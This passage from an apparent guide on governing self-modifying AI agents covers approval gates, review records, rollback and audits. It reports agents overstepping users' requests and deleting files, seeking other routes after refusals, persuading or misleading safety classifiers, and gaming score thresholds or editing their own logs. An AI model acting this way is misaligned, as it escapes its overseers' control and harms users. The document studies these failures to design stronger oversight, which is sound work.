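There is some evidence that filtering approval prompts makes people more likely to approve the overreaching actions that still reach them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. Another first set standing rules on things like spending and deleting, which cut the number of prompts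 from 18 to an average of 10.9. That group approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were still asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every action.

The comparison is exploratory, and its result may partly reflect who received the prompts. People who objected strongly to an action could ban it by rule, so the remaining prompts may have gone to more permissive users. The filter was also each person's own rules rather than a test score. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study did work with automatic checks in place, but the study had no group without them, so it can't show how much of the misplaced confidence came from seeing the checks pass.

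A team can guard against misplaced trust by stating the filter's limits beside its result, such as "no loss on 50 coding tasks; no payment tasks tested". It can also use some of the saved time to review the remaining candidates more closely. If the reviewer keeps the full 33 hours, 60 candidates get 33 minutes each, which is enough time to question someone who runs the payment system.

### The review record

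Approval requests are harder to review well when they give too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

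Chen and colleagues say a promotion gate should record the candidates it considered, the evidence for and against them, where a candidate would be promoted, the change in authority and scope, and any failures or counterexamples left out of the decision. They also require provenance and a way to roll back. Here are these requirements as six fields for a reviewer, filled in for the retry rule.

| Field | Entry |
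|---|---|
| Exact change | Adds "when a call fails, retry it up to three times" to the standing instructions, with the file's version before and after |
| Current behaviour | After a failed payment call, the agent stops and reports the error |
| Evidence and provenance | Three timeouts in the package server's log, from two tasks in one afternoon; 50 coding tasks written by the test team |
| Failures and counterexamples | In a trial on a copy of the shop, a retry created a second order; waiting was never tested |
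| Added scope or authority | Extends from downloads to every call, including payments; no new permissions |
| Rollback path | Deleting the line restores the instructions, but staff must refund any second charge by hand |

With this record, a reviewer can decide in a few minutes to reject the rule or narrow it to downloads. A reviewer who saw only a description such as "improves reliability of network calls" would probably have approved it.

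The entry for current behaviour should come from running the current and candidate versions on the same fixed cases. Chen and colleagues advise narrowing, isolating or reviewing a candidate that keeps its task score but drops a required confirmation or weakens refusals. The comparison also shows what behaviour a rejection would preserve. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* notes that refusing an update after a rule has changed may keep an obsolete rule in force.

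The record should separate the tests that helped select the candidate from tests run afterwards, a distinction that *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also draws. Counterexamples need their own field because a system that stores only its successes will leave it empty, and a reviewer who sees an empty field should ask whether anyone looked for them. Chen and colleagues call this use of negative evidence a requirement for good governance, but do not claim that it is a proven defence.

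The rollback entry should be shown to the reviewer as well as included in the operator's manual. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, likewise proposes that prompts show whether an action is recoverable.

An approval should cover only the version the reviewer read. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of merge approvals at a financial technology start-up, explains that the code-hosting site GitHub records which revision an approval applies to and, if the team has turned on the relevant protection, cancels the approval when somebody edits the change. A promotion gate can enforce the same rule by storing a fingerprint of the approved text and blocking any version that doesn't match it.

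### Summaries written by the system

The system that proposes a change can also describe it, and reviewers have good reason to want a description because the edit itself doesn't explain its purpose. Developers interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) complained that the intent of a change is often unclear when an AI wrote it.

A summary repeats its writer's mistakes and leaves out whatever the writer overlooked. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) examined 154 software fixes by GPT-5.4. Hidden tests marked 101 of them as defective, and the largest group of defects was omissions, such as a missing check. An agent that forgot a check is unlikely to say in its summary that the check is missing.

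Anthropic removes the agent's messages before its classifier judges an action, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve it. The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. When the developers restored the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on a test of actions that went beyond the user's wishes. Chen and colleagues describe automatic reviewers that judged an action high-risk but still approved it, because misleading context presented an attacker's text as the user's request.

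Those results concern models acting as reviewers, and it is still unknown whether people review better with or without a summary. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) describes a planned experiment in which developers will review agent-written changes, seeing either the edit alone or the edit with the original prompt, a short rationale or the full session record.

Until such results are available, it is safer to build the record from files and logs that the system can't edit, and to put the system's own account last, labeled as such. The display in Hossain and colleagues' study works this way. A separate recorder supplies every fact, and a sentence about the consequence links to the events behind it so that the reviewer can check it.

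### Caps, expiry and second reviewers

A cap on the number of candidates matches the queue to the time reviewers have. A team with ten hours a week and ten minutes per candidate can review 60 a week, and the gate should hold back the rest. The tester results also favour a limit per sitting, since detection fell so far after 50 prompts, though a careful ten-minute review may tire people differently from a quick prompt. Candidates need a size limit too. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61 while the number of pull requests also rose, so that number alone would have understated how much reviewers had to read. A self-modifying system could similarly fit more under a cap by bundling five lessons into one candidate.

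Requests that nobody answers should expire as refusals. Otherwise, changes could be approved just because reviewers were busy. Claude Code has a comparable rule. After its classifier issues three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it prompts the user, or ends the process if it is running where it can't prompt anyone. Some improvements will expire unreviewed, so the gate should record "expired" separately from "rejected" and allow resubmission. It should also link each resubmission to the original request and require new evidence, because agents tend to look for another route after a refusal.

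People and checkers often miss the same cases, so a second reviewer helps less than if their errors were independent. If two people each independently caught half of the harmful candidates, only one of the week's four would get through, with 67 hours of review time. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (15%), but only six of the 116 that it let through (5%). Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%.

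Difficult changes still need human reviewers despite that result. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted, and Anthropic says it doesn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high. A second reviewer is worth the time if they know something the first doesn't. For the retry rule, a developer could check the tests while someone from the payments team checks the consequences, each recording a decision before seeing the other's. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that the reviewer shouldn't be someone who benefits from the approval, which would exclude the developer whose downloads keep failing.

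If the second reviewer is a model, the person should probably read the change before the model's review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which model-written reviews shifted expert developers' attention and helped them find more minor issues, but they found no additional serious ones and saved no time.

### Inserted test cases

A team can't learn from these measures how many harmful candidates its reviewers miss. To estimate that, it can put known-bad candidates into the queue, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command. Good choices include past promotions that caused trouble and real candidates altered to widen their scope or remove a confirmation step. Each needs a complete record that looks like any other, and the gate must discard the candidate even if a reviewer approves it.

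A perfect score says less than it seems to. Suppose reviewers catch all 20 inserted cases. If their true miss rate is $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^{20}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14.$$

Reviewers who catch all 20 inserted harmful cases could still be missing about 14% of similar cases, which is the upper bound at 95% confidence. With four harmful candidates a week, that would let through about 29 a year. One miss in 20 raises the bound to about 22%. Lowering it to 5% requires 59 inserted cases with no misses, and lowering it to 1% requires 299. The bound applies only to cases like the inserted ones, so every reviewer may still miss a kind of harmful change that nobody thought to insert.

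A reviewer who rejects everything would also catch all 20 known-bad candidates, so the team should insert known-good ones too and count how many pass. It should spread both kinds over several weeks and throughout each review session, since testing only in the first hour would miss any later decline. Between tests, it is a warning sign if review times fall while the approval rate stays the same.

Inserted cases may also sharpen attention, though perhaps only briefly. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and overall detection was no better after a visible failure than before one. Feedback may help more. After participants saw their results on the first three tasks, their success with hidden defects rose from 28% to 51%,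 although practice could account for some of that. Reviewers should therefore learn promptly which inserted cases they missed. When a reviewer misses one, someone else should reread everything that reviewer has approved since the last inserted case they caught, because those changes are already in effect.

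## Undoing bad promotions and auditing the gate

Rereading old approvals helps only if the team can still withdraw what it approved. That depends on whether somebody kept the old version and how far the change has spread.

### From approval to full use

Suppose the reviewer narrows the retry rule to downloads and approves it. A cautious team would then take these steps.

1. Save the current instructions, along with the settings and tools they depend on.
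2. Apply the rule to a random 10% of download tasks for two weeks, and keep the old instructions for the rest.
3. Compare the two groups over the same days, so that a bad week for the package server affects both.
4. Extend the rule to all downloads, continue the trial, or demote the rule, which means making it a candidate again.
5. Set a date on which the rule lapses unless somebody renews it.

A limited release reduces the number of tasks a bad change can reach, but it doesn't make irreversible effects acceptable. A bad change released to a tenth of all payments still affects real customers. Expiry works well for facts that go stale, such as server names, but badly for safeguards, because a rule like "ask before sending" shouldn't disappear just because nobody renewed it.

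*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests a staged design for agents that write their own behavioural rules. A new rule is provisional, so it affects the agent during testing but doesn't yet persist. The gate replays up to three sessions with the relevant failure and up to two "protected" sessions, in which the agent did something well. The rule becomes active if it raises the target score by at least 0.05 on one failure and doesn't lower any score by 0.05 or more in any replayed session. Otherwise, the gate retires the rule, or tries again if the replays are inconclusive.

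Across 16 runs, agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate promoted 1,244. It retired 383 after replay, and 211 of those had fixed the original failure but damaged protected behaviour. A gate that checked only the original failure would have kept all 211. Average task scores were higher than the unmodified agent's in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. Runs took about 1.7 to 7 times as long. The researchers didn't test an agent that kept every rule it wrote, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the gate.

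When replay is unavailable, the gate checks the next three sessions and promotes the rule if the failure becomes less frequent. This test is weak because, without earlier records, the gate sets the earlier failure rate at 100%, so one clean session in three is enough to pass. If the failure actually occurs in half of all sessions, a useless rule passes seven times out of eight. The gate retired no rules in the four runs on command-line tasks, where replay was impossible.

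Rules that pass individually can also do harm together. In one run, the agent's lead over its unmodified twin fell from 0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks to −0.016 in the last, while the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The system checks for this by replaying all stored cases with all active rules and looking for any score that falls by 0.05 or more. The check missed the decline because the losses were small and spread over tasks that weren't stored. Tayebati and colleagues can't tell whether the rules conflicted or just crowded the agent's context. In three of the five configurations with comparable records, the lead grew over time instead. When the lead does shrink, there may be no single bad rule to remove, and the team may have to withdraw rules in batches and compare the results.

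### Restoring the earlier version

Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, compared two ways of undoing a change to the instructions of a simulated airline agent. Restoring a saved copy gave the same outcome as before the change on 95% of tasks, and two runs of an unchanged agent also agreed on 95%. Wang and Qi then hid the old instructions and had a model try to undo the change. Its three attempts matched the original outcomes on 75%, 83% and 90% of a different set of tasks, where two runs of the unchanged agent agreed on 98%. The gate rejected all three, so a system without a saved copy could have been stuck with the change.

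Saving one file isn't always enough to undo a change. If a change raises a timeout from 30 seconds to 60, the new state contains only the 60, so the undo needs a record of the 30. If the change added the setting, the undo needs a record that it didn't exist before. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested changes that a model proposed to an agent's settings, tools, files and connections. Of 478 changes that improved performance, 197 (41%) came with an undo that failed when the system started from varied states. For 149 of those 197, even a program with privileged information couldn't build a working undo from the basic set of operations. With a larger set that covered files and network connections, it succeeded on 191 of the 197. These were artificial tasks with one attempt each, so 41% isn't an estimate for deployed agents, but the result shows that a gate should test both the change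 and its undo before promotion.

A bad promotion is harder to undo once others have followed it. If the team restores Monday's whole file on Friday, it loses the good lessons added since. Deleting only the bad line keeps those lessons, but the gate tested them while the bad line was still in place. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) proposes keeping a single sequence of versions, with one release candidate at a time and special attention to regressions. This at least makes clear which version came before the fault.

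Even perfectly restoring the old version doesn't undo the effects a change had while it was active. While each of three approved changes was active, about 25% of the airline tasks had a different outcome, compared with 8% between runs of an unchanged agent, so the changes accounted for about 17 percentage points. Wang and Qi would let a change run without human approval if the platform has kept the old version and has measured how well its verifier agrees with a trusted one. That is too permissive for payments, and they concede in their own account of the platform that rollback can't take back answers or tool calls.

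### OpenClaw's saved copy and 25% limit

OpenClaw stores the previous long-term memory file before its dreaming process rewrites it. By default, the software rejects a rewrite that removes more than 25% of earlier entries. It also rejects one that omits a promoted note's source or makes the file too large. A diary file shows how many entries the rewrite added, merged and replaced, with short excerpts of the changes.

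The limit protects old entries from a careless rewrite, but it doesn't measure their importance. A rewrite of a 40-entry file may drop ten entries, including the only one that tells the agent to ask before issuing refunds. The limit also applies to each rewrite separately, so five rewrites in a row that each removed the maximum would leave about 24% of the original entries ($0.75^5 \approx 0.24$).

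The limit also doesn't stop a bad new entry. When a rewrite fails these checks, the software still adds the new notes but leaves the rest unchanged. The safeguards cover only dreaming's own changes to the memory file, not edits that a person or the agent makes directly, and they can't undo anything the agent did after reading a bad note. OpenClaw also rotates the saved copies, so a fault noticed late may be older than all of them. The documented rollback commands remove notes and diary entries that the operator generated from old sessions, but they don't restore the memory file.

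### Copies that survive a rollback

By the time somebody restores the instructions, the agent may have repeated the retry rule in a weekly summary, built it into a deployment skill and passed it to another agent. Restoring the instructions doesn't change those copies. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how leftovers in summaries, search indexes and shared copies can bring a problem back after an apparent cleanup. Chen and colleagues review one attack in which 80% of the attempts that succeeded through a skill still worked after the original record was gone.

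OpenClaw's "forget" command traces marked entries to the sessions they came from and removes the entries from the memory files, search index and saved copies. It also marks those sessions so that later dreaming runs skip them, since the next night's run could otherwise promote the same note again. But the command can't reliably identify paraphrases without a recorded source, and it doesn't change other agents' indexes, exports or external backups. If an entry also draws on a session that the operator wants to keep, the command still deletes the whole entry.

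Researchers have begun to design repairs for copies and derived material. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) withdraws everything derived from a source when that source changes, and republishes a repaired item only once the items it depends on are ready. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent that had recorded a button's label as "Add to Private Task" instead of "Attach to Private Task", an error that had spread to two more memories. One repair method deleted all three memories but wrote the same wrong label again. Another deleted everything the agent had retrieved, including useful context, so the agent named a different wrong button. The paper's proposed method followed the links between memories, looked the page up again and replaced all three correctly. This is one selected case, and the method needs a record of which memory came from which.

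Chen and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that there is little evidence on repairing such descendants or on what happens once the agent resumes learning. Most of the work they reviewed tests whether a control keeps harmful material out, restricts its use or blocks an action. Of the 12 groups of benchmarks and evaluations they compared, none tested rollback directly and only two tested it in part, though the comparison covers selected studies rather than the whole field. There is some evidence for simple removal. In component tests of Mao and colleagues' risk filter, agents didn't retrieve skills that the filter had retired, but the tests didn't follow everything those skills had already influenced.

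A team that claims to have undone a promotion should list the copies it found, the ones it repaired and tested, and the places it couldn't inspect. It should also let the agent learn again for a while, then repeat the tests.

### What monitoring can detect

Before any of this can begin, somebody has to notice that a promotion was bad. Suppose the team compares success rates under the old and new versions, using a two-sided 5% test, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from $p_1$ to $p_2$. The number of tasks needed for each version is roughly

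$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The table assumes that each version handles 50 tasks a day.

| Fall in success rate | Tasks per version | Days | Extra failures under the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | 290 | 6 | 29 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 | 22 | 55 |
| 80% to 78% | 6,500 | 130 | 130 |
| 80% to 79% | 25,600 | 512 | 256 |

A common correction for whole-number counts raises the number of tasks needed per version to about 310 for a ten-point fall and 6,600 for a two-point fall. Small falls do more total damage before they are detected, because the number of tasks needed grows faster than the added failure rate shrinks. With 300 tasks per version, the chance of detecting a two-point fall is only about 9%. Ten such falls would lower the agent's success rate from 80% to 60%, possibly without any alarm distinguishable from noise. Comparing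 the latest version with the original would probably reveal the total loss with about 80 tasks per version.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reviewing recently added skills whenever performance falls in any category of tasks. This can catch damage that an overall average hides, but each category has fewer tasks, which makes declines harder to detect. If 300 tasks per version divide evenly into ten categories, performance in a category must fall by about 33 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Testing all ten categories at the 5% level also gives about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent.

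Success rates can also stay flat while results change for individual users. Across Wang and Qi's three changes, 20 task outcomes went from success to failure and 18 went the other way. Rare harms are even harder to detect. If 300 tasks produce no double charges, the true rate of double charges could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence.

### Auditing the gate

An audit evaluates the rule that let changes through, rather than the agent, which monitoring covers. The auditor should not have built the gate or benefit from its promotions, and should work on a copy of the system.

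| Check | Result that suggests a failing gate | Innocent explanation to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Find out who can edit thresholds and logs | The agent's account can change either, or a change has no named author | Approved maintenance, or scheduled deletion of old logs |
| Replay past decisions | The recorded evidence and rule lead to a different decision | A scheduled recalibration, a model update or ordinary variation between runs |
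| Test a random sample of rejected candidates | Many of them help on new tasks | Luck, a change in the tasks, or rejection because the candidate lacked authorization |
| Compare predicted and later gains | Later gains fall far below the predictions | The normal shrinkage of high scores, or harder tasks |
| Plot scores near the threshold | Far more scores lie just above it than just below | Scores that move in steps, or repeated testing of waiting candidates |

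The auditor should check access first because the other checks rely on the records. The auditor should use the agent's account to try to change a threshold and delete a log entry, since the written permissions may not match what the software enforces. The auditor also needs the command history, because overriding OpenClaw's thresholds for a single run leaves the configuration file unchanged. Maintenance records and the log retention schedule should account for any legitimate changes or gaps.

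To replay a decision, the auditor applies the rule in force at the time to the stored scores, and the result should match the original decision exactly. Rerunning the tests will give slightly different scores, so the auditor should repeat them several times with the original model, if it is still available.

A broken judge can pass this check by always giving the same score. On Wang and Qi's platform, a language model scored training data for variety and was supposed to lower the score when a few tasks dominated. In the deployed setting, it returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, however lopsided the data were. The researchers found the fault when they removed the information about imbalance and the score didn't change. An auditor can test any criterion this way, by removing the information it is supposed to depend on. If the score doesn't change, the auditor should also try cases where that information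 ought to decide the result, because another fault may already have pushed the score to its minimum.

An auditor can estimate how many improvements the gate missed by retesting a random sample of rejected candidates. Suppose the gate rejected 400 candidates in a year, and nine of a sample of 60 help on new tasks. That suggests about 60 missed improvements, with a 95% range of roughly 32 to 104. If the test passes 5% of useless candidates, luck could account for about three of the nine, so the auditor should retest all nine on further tasks. Candidates that the gate refused on grounds of authority don't count as missed improvements, however useful they are. Running old tasks too will show whether a candidate has become useful only recently.

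This check requires the gate to keep the candidates it rejects. OpenClaw's nightly reports give only the number of candidates rejected for each reason, without their text, and leave out candidates excluded at the ranking stage.

Because of the optimizer's curse, promoted candidates usually do less well later than their scores predicted, even when the gate is sound. Suppose candidates' true gains average zero with a standard deviation of three points, and measurement error has a standard deviation of five. If both follow a bell curve, the average true gain behind a measured gain of ten points is

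$$10 \times \frac{3^2}{3^2+5^2} \approx 2.6 \text{ points}.$$

A later gain of two or three points is therefore normal, while repeated gains near zero, or losses, suggest a failing gate. The auditor can check whether harder tasks are the cause by running the old version on the same later tasks. In one of Wang and Qi's experiments, the chosen candidate scored 20 points lower on held-out tasks than on the tasks used to choose it. They attributed 9 of those points to a difference between the two sets of tasks and 11 to choosing the candidate with the highest score. The experiment had only 20 held-out tasks, so none of these figures was statistically clear, and the drop didn't recur in a second test on retail tasks.

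The auditor can also report what Chen and colleagues call the safe promotion rate, the share of all promotions that meet the conditions for a safe one. If 30 of 40 promotions pass, four fail and nobody can assess the other six, the rate is between 75% and 90%. Dropping the six would give 88% and hide the uncertainty. The rate is undefined for a gate that promoted nothing, so such a gate shouldn't get a perfect score.

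A cluster of scores just above a threshold may mean that someone, or an optimizer, adjusted candidates until they passed. Suppose the threshold is 0.75, and 45 scores lie between 0.75 and 0.76 while 15 lie between 0.74 and 0.75. If candidates were equally likely to land on either side, at least 45 of the 60 would pass less than once in 5,000 times. But a gate that rescores waiting candidates every night, as OpenClaw does, will promote a candidate whose score rises slowly on the first night it passes, so many promotion scores will be just above the threshold even without such adjustment. The auditor should therefore make this comparison using each candidate's first score, including those of rejected candidates. Scores can also bunch because of rounding or small test sets. With 40 tasks marked right or wrong, every score is a multiple of 0.025.

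If an innocent explanation doesn't hold up, the team should suspend automatic promotion and retest everything the gate has promoted since the last clean audit, starting with changes that other agents have copied.
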